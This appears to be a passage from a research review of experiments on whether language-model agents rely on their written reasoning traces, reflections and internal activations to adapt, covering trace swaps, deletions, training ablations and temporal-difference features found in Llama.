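In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) swapped reasoning traces in an agent, gpt-oss-20b, that had to cross a nine-by-nine grid, pick up a key and pass through a locked door to reach a goal. They combined the prompt for one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move, then made the model choose immediately between left, right, up and down. They used 396 of these mismatched pairs and 396 matched ones, with the reasoning cut off at about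 10%, 50% or 90% of its length.

At the latest cut, the agent chose the move that the reasoning had led to in 98.5% of matched pairs and 68.9% of mismatched ones. So the agent usually followed the transplanted reasoning over the map, which it could still read. Telling it to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the move in only 5.8% of cases, and to the intended move in only 1.0%.

The results for early cuts are harder to interpret. With only a tenth of the transplanted reasoning, the model gave an average probability of about 0.6 or more to the move the full reasoning led to. In ordinary runs, it gave the move it eventually made a probability of only 0.35 over the first tenth of its own reasoning. The choice of pairs may have contributed to this difference. Before any reasoning, the model leaned towards moving right, and gave that move a probability of 0.66 in the decisions where it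 eventually moved right. Transplanted traces that led right would therefore have seemed influential from the start.

Okcu and colleagues also tracked how each decision formed by interrupting the reasoning at many points and forcing the model to choose a move. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically 49% of the way through the trace. When the trace contained a clear statement of the decision, the preference had nearly always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

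The model began with little preference for its eventual move, so the decision formed while it was writing the first half of the trace. Early settling therefore does not show that the model did not need its trace. The interruptions cannot separate the effect of the text in that half from the effect of the computation behind it, because the forced choice could draw on both. They suggest that the second half often added little to the choice, like the idle steps that Li and colleagues identified.

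Appending a sentence that said the model's second choice was the correct move made the model switch to it in every case where it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7. When that probability was 0.95 or above, the model still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. Because the non-neutral sentence names an answer, this test measures deference to a stated answer more than use of reasoning.

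Edits to activations had much less effect. The researchers edited activations at the last 12 or so reasoning tokens, where they could use the activations to predict how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random direction did. Replacing all the activations at those positions with activations from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. The edits covered only certain layers and positions, and the model could still read the rest of the original reasoning, so these results do not show that activations matter less than text.

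The grid world also gave the agent nothing to learn. Each prompt showed the complete map and whether the agent held the key, but no earlier moves or results. By contrast, in the file-locking swaps after a toggle, the agent had to derive the current value from its history. The grid-world result is evidence that a trace also steers the next action in a larger model from another developer, but it does not show whether the trace carries lessons from experience.

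### Training and resistance to a conflicting trace

How strongly an agent follows its trace depends on its training. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed agents through training on household tasks, simulated science experiments and tool calls. The training examples contained reasoning followed by an action. At successive checkpoints, they compared the action the agent chose after reasoning with the one it chose when made to act immediately.

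Actions chosen with reasoning and actions chosen without it improved in parallel. The reasoned actions stayed better throughout, but their lead did not grow, and this was also true on unseen tasks. The two methods also came to choose the same action more often. Training on examples with reasoning therefore improved the agents' ability to act without it. The forward passes had apparently become better at choosing an action directly from the prompt, which contains the agent's instructions, its past actions and their results.

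The researchers then gave each checkpoint a trace that supported a different action. In all three environments, later checkpoints were more likely to keep the action they would have chosen without reasoning. This may be because an agent's prompt is much longer than its reasoning, so training on the action mainly strengthens the direct route from prompt to action. Direct and reasoned answers did not converge in the same way on exam questions with short prompts, which supports this explanation.

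Liu and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the training. For 30% of the examples, they trained the model on the reasoning but not on the action that followed. Resistance to conflicting traces then no longer grew, and performance on unfamiliar tasks improved in most settings. With reinforcement learning, for example, a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on unfamiliar household tasks rose from 44% to 52%. Developers can therefore raise or lower a model's reliance on the trace.

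In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) produced a much larger change in resistance. They trained Qwen3-8B to choose between an expert's action and one the model had proposed before training. The model reasoned first, but its accuracy reward depended only on the choice. They then tested it on 400 new pairs from the household tasks. In one condition, they inserted plausible but wrong reasoning as if the model had written it, and let the model complete only the choice.

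| Condition and measure | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning, correct choice | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| No reasoning, correct choice | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Wrong reasoning inserted, correct choice | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Wrong reasoning inserted, choice follows it | 81.75% | 28.25% |

With wrong reasoning in place, the original model chose neither the expert's action nor the one the reasoning favoured in 16% of its answers, and the trained model did so in 21%. So even when a model didn't follow the wrong reasoning, it didn't always make the right choice.

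The trained model could not write out a check of the inserted reasoning, so its resistance came from computation within its forward passes. It may have learned to judge the actions directly from the prompt and to rely on that judgement over the inserted text, or it may have become better at recognising flaws in reasoning as it read. Its accuracy without reasoning rose from 46.25% to 80.75%, which favours the first explanation. Direct judgement could account for much of the resistance even if error checking did not improve.

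The inserted text still strongly affected the trained model, whose accuracy was 30 points lower with wrong reasoning than with none. On at least 30% of the pairs, then, the wrong reasoning changed a correct choice to an incorrect one. An experimenter could help to separate the two explanations by inserting correct reasoning in cases that the model gets wrong by itself. A model that simply trusts its direct judgement should resist correct reasoning as much as wrong reasoning, while a model that checks what it reads should accept the correct reasoning.

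Neither explanation involves learning within the context. The model acquired its better judgement through weight updates, and in each test it made one choice from a fixed history. Resistance would be relevant to adaptation if it grew during an episode as evidence accumulated. For example, an agent that had seen action A move it left five times might reject a trace in which A moves it right, even though it had accepted the same trace after seeing the move once. If the agent had to act immediately and without notes, the increased resistance would be evidence that its forward passes were using the accumulated results.

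Training can also reduce the effect of truncation. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes giving a model only the opening of a trace and training it to reproduce the answers that a copy of it gave after the whole trace. The trained models lost much less accuracy when their reasoning was cut short. A small truncation effect may therefore mean that a model has learned to do the remaining reasoning without writing it out, even if it once needed the full text.

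### Training on irrelevant traces

Training can even succeed with traces that have nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some models learned from solutions alone, and others from solutions preceded by a record of A\*, a standard search algorithm, working on the same maze. For a third group, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with a search of a different maze. Every model had 500,000 training examples.

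| Training mazes and data | Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops, solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Without loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Without loops, irrelevant traces | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls, irrelevant traces | 45.8% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

Each entry is the share of test mazes for which the model produced a valid path. The models trained on irrelevant traces did at least as well as those trained on correct ones in every column, and sometimes far better. None of their valid paths came after a valid search of the maze. After further reinforcement learning, the model trained on loop-free mazes with irrelevant traces produced valid paths for 99.5% of loop-free mazes, but its traces were still invalid.

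The experiment shows that a model can learn to solve these mazes without learning to write a correct search. It does not show that the trace has no effect on the solution at test time, because the researchers varied the traces only in training and let the models write one before each solution. The solutions-only model was trained differently, so its 10% is not the score the others would get without their traces.

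The irrelevant text could still help by giving the network more positions at which to compute, as filler did for DeepSeek V3 on systems of equations. The network was trained with a long trace before every solution, so it could have learned to use those positions to work on the path. The text might also carry information about the maze that a validator of A\* steps does not detect, although random pairing did little to encourage this.

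We also can't tell from the comparison how the model trained on correct traces reaches its solutions. It could depend on its search record even though another model solves problems without one, just as the two constructed temporal-difference networks computed similar estimates in different places. Results from a mixed training set give this some support. When Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the traces, accuracy fell, and it recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. A model might learn to rely on traces that are always relevant and ignore traces that never are, but have trouble with an unpredictable mixture. Swapping the trained models' traces at test time would directly test whether the models depend on them.

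Invalid traces may still be useful. When a model trained on correct traces solved mazes harder than those in training, only about half of its correct solutions came after a fully valid search. But the validator rejects a trace at its first illegal operation, so a rejected trace could still contain most of the right path.

### Altered thoughts in ReAct agents

Researchers have also altered the reasoning in an agent's worked examples, which needs no training. A ReAct prompt usually includes a few solved tasks with the thoughts written out. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati changed where these thoughts appeared and what they contained, including versions that gave no useful guidance. The changes had little effect on the agent's success, which depended much more on how closely the solved tasks resembled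 the new one. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite this finding as a reason not to credit ReAct's gains to the interleaved reasoning itself.

Altering the thoughts in the examples affects the agent's own trace only indirectly. An agent that reads uninformative thoughts may imitate them, or it may still write something useful about its task. A null result therefore shows that the agent did not need good reasoning in its examples, though it may still have needed its own. The sensitivity to similar tasks suggests that these agents adapted largely by following the pattern of actions in the examples. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, models often picked up such patterns better without a trace.

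## Deleting earlier reasoning and reflections from the history

An agent that works over many turns accumulates text in its history, such as reasoning from earlier steps and reflections on failed attempts. If it has stored what it learned in this text, removing the text should undo the learning. Some researchers delete this text from an existing agent's history, which tests whether that agent relies on it. Others train a new agent that never has the text, which tests whether an agent can learn the task without it.

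The two designs can produce different results. Suppose an agent in FrozenLake-Obscure has learned to write "A is left" after its first move and to look for that note later. If the note is deleted, the agent may go wrong even though its history still records the move. An agent trained without notes might learn to use the recorded move directly. It might also be a weaker player overall, in which case a low score would reflect its training more than the missing note.

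### Eight models on tool-use tasks

Services that route a conversation from one AI provider to another often remove the earlier reasoning, because providers restrict how it can be passed on. Li and colleagues measured how this affects performance on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where a model carries out a user's requests by calling software tools. Each task has two to eight turns, and each turn can involve several calls. They applied their deletion operator, described earlier, to every turn before the current one, and an automatic checker graded the session.

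Their main measure is a difference in success rates:

deletion sensitivity = success with earlier reasoning kept − success with it deleted

| Model | Success, kept | Success, deleted | Deletion sensitivity | Sessions with a repeated call, kept → deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% | +51.3 points | 18.5% → 26.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% | +16.5 | 15.0% → 7.8% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% | +1.3 | 30.3% → 30.2% |
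| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% | −0.1 | 38.5% → 34.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% | −0.2 | 34.3% → 35.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% | −0.5 | 44.4% → 46.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% | −3.1 | 37.1% → 36.4% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% | −3.9 | 16.8% → 22.7% |

Model size did not predict the effect. Among the three models with 32 billion parameters, it ranged from no measurable change to a loss of 51.3 points. R1-Distill-14B's gain of 3.9 points is statistically clear, but the model failed almost every task in both conditions.

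Qwen3's official chat template removes reasoning from before the latest user message, which may explain the small effects for Qwen3. Li and colleagues passed every request through each model's official template, so unless they worked around the removal, the Qwen3 models received the same prompt in both conditions. Qwen3-14B's gain, whose confidence interval only just excludes zero, would then be due to chance.

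On the same benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3 models scored up to 5% higher with a template that kept their earlier reasoning. This gain is close to the noise, since changing the random seed moved multi-turn scores by up to about 3%. Putting the whole conversation into one user message instead of separate messages had a larger effect, lowering scores by 6 to 8%.

In a further test, Li and colleagues deleted 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of Qwen3-32B's earlier reasoning, and success stayed between 53.0% and 56.5%. They take this as evidence that the trace does not work as a store of results, because deleting more of a store should do more damage. The template may have made this result inevitable too. Even if it did not, results from a model unaffected by full deletion can't show how losses grow in a model that is sensitive to deletion. Deleting more reasoning did do more damage in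 Baichuan-M2-32B, which lost 37 points when reasoning was deleted from the first 40% of turns and 51 points when it was deleted from all earlier turns.

### Compensation, looping and quiet failure

Li and colleagues also examined the sequences of tool calls, because success rates do not show how a model behaves after its earlier reasoning is deleted.

A model compensates when it redoes the deleted work and still succeeds. Qwen3-8B completed one task in 6 calls with its reasoning in the history and in 410 without it. On another task, it needed only one extra call. Li and colleagues conclude that the model reworked the deleted steps, but the number of calls is weak evidence for this. A run of 410 calls could include a long loop that happened to end in the right state, and if the template removed the reasoning in both conditions, the two runs differed only by chance.

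A model loops when it repeats a call without making progress. R1-Distill-14B looped in 16.8% of sessions when its reasoning was kept, and in 66.4% when the reasoning was deleted from only the first 40% of turns. In one session it listed the same directory 418 times. Deleting the reasoning from all earlier turns raised the rate only to 22.7%. Missing information cannot explain why partial deletion led to more looping, because full deletion removes more information. The model may have had trouble with a history in which only some turns contained reasoning.

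A model that fails quietly stops early and leaves the task in the wrong state, without a burst of repeated calls. On one task, Baichuan-M2-32B reached the correct state in four calls when its earlier reasoning stayed in the history. When that reasoning was deleted, it changed to another folder and stopped. It could still read every earlier call and result, and GLM-Z1-32B kept nearly all of its success under the same deletion. Baichuan may have copied the pattern of its altered history and stopped reasoning, as Qwen3-8B mostly did in the file-locking run without a chat template. Li and colleagues counted calls and successes but did not measure the length of new reasoning, so their data cannot confirm this. If this explanation is right, deleting the old reasoning also stopped the model from producing new reasoning, and the loss of 51.3 points is a poor measure of what the old reasoning contained.

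### Coding agents that redo the work

*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* gives stronger evidence of compensation. The researchers ran two coding agents, Mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent, on the same 100 real software bugs, both using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A turn in this study is one model call with its reasoning, commands and output. The researchers deleted content either as soon as a turn ended or two turns later. The table shows the results for complete deletion, with Mini-SWE-agent's result first in each pair.

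| Deleted from past turns | Timing | Bugs fixed, of 100 | Change in median number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 72.6 and 74.6 (average of five runs) | – |
| Reasoning | Delayed | 74 and 72 | +11% and −4% |
| Reasoning | Immediate | 75 and 77 | +105% and +35% |
| Tool output | Delayed | 69 and 70 | +19% and +73% |
| Tool output | Immediate | 14 and 0 | +476% and up to the 200-turn limit |

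The agents fixed as many bugs when their past reasoning was deleted immediately, but they took more turns and reread files at nearly twice the usual rate. Across the settings that deleted only reasoning, they wrote up to five times as much new reasoning per turn as usual. Delaying deletion by two turns removed most of the extra turns and rereading, which suggests that the agents mainly used their most recent reasoning.

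When the software deleted all tool output immediately, the agents never saw the contents of the files they opened, but when it deleted only some, they could recover the lost content by opening the files again. The software chose which outputs to delete at random, and the agents fetched a deleted output again 1.5 to 5 times as often as one it kept, so the deletion itself probably caused the extra reading. The researchers therefore warn that success after deletion does not prove the deleted content was unnecessary.

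### A study in which deletion raised scores

*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* also used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 80 coding, office, security and web tasks. Deleting all past reasoning while keeping the actions and observations raised the average reward from 0.627 to 0.718. Most of the gain came from security tasks (0.442 to 0.674) and web tasks (0.585 to 0.685), while the reward on coding tasks hardly changed.

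Old reasoning may have hurt performance on those tasks, but another result from the study makes this less convincing. When the researchers deleted a random 5% of the reasoning tokens, the average reward rose to 0.680, a rise more than half as large as the one from deleting all of them. Deleting 10%, 20% or 40% gave about the same reward. Some other feature of the unaltered runs may have lowered the security scores, or the baseline may have been low by chance. Small samples can mislead in this kind of experiment. Li and colleagues first measured a 10-point loss for GLM-Z1-32B on 40 tasks, but the loss was only 1.3 points on the full set.

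In the same study's fixed-history tests, deletion did lower scores. On an office task, the agent scored 0.872 both with all of its past reasoning and with only the latest piece. Removing only the latest piece lowered the score to 0.760, and removing everything lowered it to 0.675. In a separate comparison on the same kind of saved state, the agent scored 0.815 after full deletion, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

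Once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, clearing its reasoning left the score unchanged at 0.759, but the agent wrote two and a half times as much new reasoning, so it still had some work to redo. In a sample of points from other runs, agents later reworked or replanned something in 67% of cases where a conclusion existed only in their reasoning, compared with 36% where it was also in code, files or feedback. This comparison is observational, and harder tasks may produce both more unsaved conclusions and more replanning.

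### Why the deletion results differ

Except for the tests that deleted tool output, all of these experiments left the actions and their results in the context. The agents therefore still had the data to work out most conclusions again, and the findings differ partly because this was easier in some experiments than in others. A coding agent can also reopen a file or read its own changes.

The amount of reasoning left in the context does not explain the pattern. Li and colleagues always kept the reasoning from the current turn, which could cover several tool calls, and two models still collapsed. The coding agents had no past reasoning in their context because it was deleted immediately, yet they fixed as many bugs as before.

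Training is a more likely cause. Both studies in which agents performed well after full deletion used a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek advises developers to discard old reasoning, so its models have probably learned to work from histories without it. A model rarely trained on such histories may fail for that reason alone.

These studies also measure only whether an agent completes its task, so they cannot provide an adaptation gain with and without the text.

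### Training new agents with different memories

Jiang and colleagues come closer to a test of learning, because their reflecting agents make up to three attempts at the same puzzle or shopping task. Their training method, LaMer, normally keeps both the record of an agent's earlier attempts and its reflections in memory. The researchers also trained agents with only the record or only the reflections. They prompted all the agents to reason step by step before acting, so the agents could use current reasoning even though the model's built-in thinking mode was off.

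The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within three attempts. The last two rows are for an agent trained on single attempts, first without memory and then with both kinds of memory added only at test time.

| Training and memory | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attempts, records only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Three attempts, reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
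| Three attempts, both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |
| Single attempts, no memory | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| Single attempts, both added at test time | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Jiang and colleagues credit reflection with gains of 21.6, 11.0 and 3.5 points. Those figures compare agents that had only reflections with agents that had only records, so they combine the effect of adding reflections with the effect of removing records. Comparing the first and third rows isolates the effect of reflections, which is a gain of 21.1 points on Sokoban, 4.9 on Minesweeper and none on Webshop.

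At least 7.6 points of the 21.1-point Sokoban gain come from differences in what the two agents learned in training, rather than from reading reflections. The agent with both kinds of memory solved 42.4% of puzzles on its first attempt, before it had any memory to read. The agent with only records solved 34.8% in three attempts, so its first-attempt score was no higher than that. The ablation results do not include first-attempt scores for each agent, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from better play and how much from greater improvement across attempts.

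Adding memory at test time raised the scores of the agent trained on single attempts by 3.8 points on Sokoban and 5.3 on Minesweeper, and lowered its Webshop score slightly. Access to the text alone did not produce a large gain. The agent had not been trained to write useful reflections or act on them, and the experiment does not show which of these skills it lacked.

In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also trained an agent across attempts, with its past reflections as its only memory of earlier attempts. Its success rate on Sokoban rose from 40.6% to 77.3% as it made more attempts. This measure is cumulative, so part of the rise could come from having more chances. A conventionally trained agent reached 71.9%. The ablations change other parts of the training, so they do not test whether the agent needs its reflections.

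### Reflections that improve the weights

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses reflections to train a model. The model attempts a task, receives feedback, and writes a reflection if it did not fully succeed. It then tries again with the reflection in its prompt. When the second attempt succeeds, the researchers train the model to produce that attempt from the task alone.

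They compared the full method with two reduced versions. The version without memory still writes reflections but does not carry successful ones over to later training tasks. The version without reflection shows the model its raw first attempt and tells it to do better. The tasks were FrozenLake, Sokoban and HotpotQA. The model was not given the rules of the first two, and in HotpotQA it searches for the answer to a question. The table shows average reward, where 1 is perfect.

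| Model and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Full method | No memory | No reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

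Removing the reflection lowered the final reward in all six cases. Removing the memory made little difference and slightly helped Olmo-3-7B on Sokoban, perhaps because the memory contained mistaken lessons. A raw first attempt by itself raised Qwen3-4B's reward on Sokoban from 0.06 to 0.59, about two thirds of the full improvement. On FrozenLake, the same version did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning.

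In the final test, the model gets no feedback and writes no reflection, so the scores measure what training stored in the weights, not whether a model needs a reflection to adapt within a context. The second attempts during training are more relevant to that question, and they scored higher than the first attempts throughout. Even there, removing the reflection removes both its text and the computation used to write it.

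### What a useful reflection might be doing

When a reflection improves the next attempt, the agent may have learned during the writing itself. It may work out why it failed as it writes, with each sentence building on the previous one, and reach a conclusion that it could not reach while acting. Sokoban fits this reading fairly well. The prompt contains the rules and the whole board from the start, so a failed attempt reveals no hidden facts. Instead, the agent gets a chance to plan again, knowing a mistake it made.

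The reflection could instead summarize information that the agent can also get from its history. In Minesweeper, a failed attempt reveals the position of a mine, and the next attempt uses the same board. The history contains that position, and a reflection only makes it easier to find. This would explain why agents with only reflections did at least as well as those with both reflections and history. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shorter memories gave more focused guidance.

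A third possibility is that the reflection is simply a better prompt. Advice such as "plan several moves ahead" could help with any puzzle, whatever happened in the last attempt. One sample reflection from Jiang and colleagues contradicts itself. It recommends a Minesweeper cell because no opened cell is next to it, then supports the choice with the number shown in a neighbouring cell, which must already be open. If a reflection like this helps, its accuracy is probably not the reason.

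Replacing the agent's reflection with another text could help to separate these explanations. If the reflection helps by giving general advice, one from another puzzle should work almost as well. If it helps as a compressed record, an accurate summary written by a simple program should be enough. If neither substitute helps, the agent probably needs the particular conclusion it reached in its own reflection, although it may have reached that conclusion in its activations before writing it down.

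Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, removed one of these ambiguities by dividing the work between two models. One model, the reflector, reads the records of several attempts and writes a system prompt. A second model, the actor, then attempts new tasks with that prompt but never sees the records. The actor's weights stay fixed, so lessons from past attempts can reach it only through the prompt. Reflectors trained to write these prompts did better than an untrained one on most types of task that they had not seen in training.

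In this arrangement, the actor depends completely on the text, but the reflector does the learning when it turns the records into advice. The prompt could also help for reasons unrelated to the records, because training may have taught the reflector to write good general instructions. Testing on unfamiliar kinds of task rules out a memorised prompt for each kind, but not advice that helps with all of them. Giving the reflector records from an unrelated task would show how much of the improvement depends on what the records contain.

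## Evidence that activations can compute or learn without a written trace

If an agent still adapts after an experimenter removes its reasoning trace, it may be learning in its activations, but the result does not show how. To look for the learning more directly, researchers can record a network's activations while it adapts, search them for quantities a learning algorithm would need, and change those quantities to see whether behaviour changes too.

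### Temporal-difference errors in Llama

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) reports early evidence of this kind. Meta's language model Llama 3 70B played a game with two choices per episode. It went left or right to reach one of two states, then left or right again to collect a reward. The first move never earned a reward, so choosing it well meant taking the later reward into account. The researchers sampled each move directly from the model's probabilities for the possible actions, so the model wrote no reasoning. Over 100 runs of 30 episodes, it did clearly better than chance and often found the best route. The 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

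The researchers then fitted simple learning rules to the model's choices. The best fit was Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference (TD) learning that estimates the value of each action in each state. A version that considered only immediate rewards fit less well, and a rule that repeated frequent actions did worse than chance.

If Llama was doing something like Q-learning, its activations should contain something like a TD error, the difference between the value it expected and the one it found. Each token's activations at a given depth are a list of 8,192 numbers, and a single number often mixes several concepts. The researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express the list as a combination of a few active features, and compared these features with the TD errors of the fitted Q-learning model at the same moments. The best-matching feature, in the 34th of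 the model's 80 blocks, had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. It also jumped when the rewards or the layout changed without warning during a run.

Before each choice, the researchers then replaced the activations in that block with a reconstruction in which the feature was zero. Llama earned less, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Removing the feature least correlated with the TD error did not make its choices less like Q-learning. When the researchers set the TD feature to a strongly negative value, features in later blocks tracked values and TD errors less closely.

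Two other tasks gave similar results. In one, Llama read the moves of Q-learning agents in a five-by-five grid and predicted what they would do next. It predicted the same moves better when the prompt contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones, so it was using the rewards. Zeroing four TD features made its predictions worse. In the other task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk between linked nodes and predicted the next node. TD errors can also teach a learner which states tend to follow which. Features correlated far more strongly with these errors (up to 0.60) than with surprise at the next node (0.18). Removing the best-matching feature lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

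This is direct evidence that a large model can compute something close to a TD error without writing it out, and that the model's behaviour depends on this computation. It is less certain that Llama runs Q-learning. A correlation of 0.58 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained, and it was the highest of many correlations. The control is also fairly weak, because a feature that hardly correlates with the TD error may rarely be active, and removing a rarely active feature would do little anyway.

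A simpler rule, copying the episode with the highest reward, could also do well in the two-choice game. The game has only four routes, and Demircan and colleagues filled the first seven episodes with random moves. If those moves were equally likely, the best route would appear at least once in 87% of runs. The researchers did not fit this copying rule to the model's choices.

### Value signals in models that reason

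Later studies found related signals in other models, but in settings with written reasoning. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) used 300 conversations in which an assistant had to guess a hidden requirement for rewriting a paragraph, such as including a dash, and received only +1 or −1 after each try. The study compared Qwen3-8B's activations just before and just after the text met the requirement. The difference gave a direction that also separated the two cases for requirements not used to compute it. Pushing the activations along this direction while the model solved mathematics problems made it backtrack less, and pushing them the other way made it backtrack more.

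The model therefore has an internal estimate of whether it is on the right track, and this estimate affects what it does. But Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the conversations, including thoughts that stated the requirement once the assistant had found it. Qwen could read the requirement there, so it did not have to learn anything from the feedback.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that fewer than 1% of the numbers in a model's activations could predict whether it would answer correctly. Another small set tracked temporal-difference (TD) errors from one paragraph of the model's reasoning to the next, rising after unexpected progress and falling after a mistake. Zeroing the top 1% of the first set in a single early layer cut a 7-billion-parameter model's score on mathematics problems from 75.2% to 37.0%, while zeroing a random 1% made no clear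 difference. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the chosen positions may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, where damage could disrupt reasoning for other reasons. The TD errors also concern the model's progress through its own trace, not feedback from an environment.

### Results stored at the recorded events

The whole computation is easier to follow in a small network. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer that outputs only an action, so it cannot use a written trace to learn. In each new environment, the network reads a record of another agent's exploration, with one token for each move and its reward, then reads its own current state and must choose the best action. Fang and Rajan trained it on the correct actions in many environments and tested it in new ones where every state had an unfamiliar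 description.

In a five-by-five grid, the network often went straight to the reward when given a record in which the reward appeared only once. When the record showed a roundabout route, the network took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves.

The researchers also used a maze shaped like a branching tree with 127 places. From most of them, the right move is back towards the root. The network has to choose between a left and right branch only at the six places on the path from the root to the reward. Simple classifiers could determine from the activations at each recorded move whether it lay on that path, although the original record did not include this information. In the last layer, the network needed only the records that involved its current place. It still chose correctly when the researchers restricted it further to records on the path, but did worse when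 they allowed only records off the path.

The network had therefore worked out part of the solution while processing the history and stored it at the tokens for the recorded moves. These results work like notes, but nobody can read them in the text. If a language model also stores results this way, deleting its reasoning but keeping the event history would leave them available to the model. Deleting an event would remove both the data and whatever the model had worked out at that event's tokens.

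The results also suggest caution in interpreting Llama's features as values. A classifier could read the value of each state from the grid network's activations, but straight-line distance to the goal explained the signal better. In the tree maze, the network represented values only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide its navigation. Fang and Rajan conclude that the network used neither standard value learning nor step-by-step planning. Some of Llama's value-like features could likewise track something else, and removing a distance signal would also harm navigation. The small network is still evidence that activations can support one-shot learning from a reward, though only after training designed for that purpose.

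### Learning from rewards or imitating attempts

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim about ordinary language models in *Reward Is Enough*. They gave a model the same task repeatedly and kept its past attempts and their numerical scores in the prompt. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of problems at least once in 50 attempts, compared with 49% when the 50 attempts were independent.

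Song and colleagues argue that the process is probably reinforcement learning because it behaves like reinforcement learning. The model's answers improved as attempts accumulated, but improved less when the researchers set every score to zero or kept only the last three attempts. They also argue more generally that when a network with fixed weights improves on unfamiliar tasks, the only plausible explanation is that its forward pass implements a reinforcement learning algorithm.

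That conclusion does not account for the written text. In the Game of 24, the model wrote out four steps of working in each attempt, and the working stayed in the prompt. The model could therefore have learned through either its current reasoning or the reasoning retained from earlier attempts. The best-performing version also included instructions to try something different in one round and build on the highest-scoring attempts in the next, which gave the model part of a learning strategy.

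Song and colleagues also found that in 597 of Qwen3-32B's 2,048 attention heads (29%), attention to an earlier response correlated with its score, where chance would give about 5%. But good responses also differ from bad ones in their wording, and they may come later in the prompt, so a head could follow those differences without using the score. Song and colleagues' stronger test used abstracts of papers published after the model's training data ended, which the model could not have memorised. Its versions kept getting closer to the abstracts over 200 attempts, while other methods levelled off.

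In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the score more directly by keeping the attempts and changing only their scores. On programming problems and simulated science tasks, Qwen3.5-9B improved about as much with random scores, or none, as with true ones. Reversing the scores so that the worst attempts seemed best hurt its performance only a little. In the science tasks, the prompt asked for one action without explanation and replies were limited to 32 tokens, so the model had almost no room to reason in writing.

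The researchers then measured how often Qwen3.5-9B's new programs matched one of ten earlier attempts.

| What the prompt contains | New programs that match an earlier attempt |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 16.3% |
| Earlier attempts without scores | 34.3% |
| Earlier attempts with true scores | 30.5% |
| Earlier attempts, all labelled as failures | about 27% |
| Earlier attempts and an instruction not to repeat them | about 30% |

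Seeing an attempt made the model more likely to reproduce it, even if the attempt had failed. True scores made the model favour good attempts over bad ones, but a score changed an attempt's probability by at most about 14% as much as showing the attempt did. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised its copying rate from 3.0% to 13.2%. Kwon and colleagues conclude that this kind of adaptation is closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning.

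Their comparison across six models is less convincing than it looks because it counts ties as evidence against reward learning. Of 360 pairs of a model and a problem, 213 showed no improvement with true scores. Of the other 147, they counted only 14 as sensitive to rewards, meaning that true scores beat both random and reversed ones. But if scores had no effect, true scores would still come first by chance about a third of the time, or in roughly 49 cases. The lower count suggests that many results were ties, perhaps because the model solved the problem in every condition, which would make it impossible to tell whether it learned from rewards.

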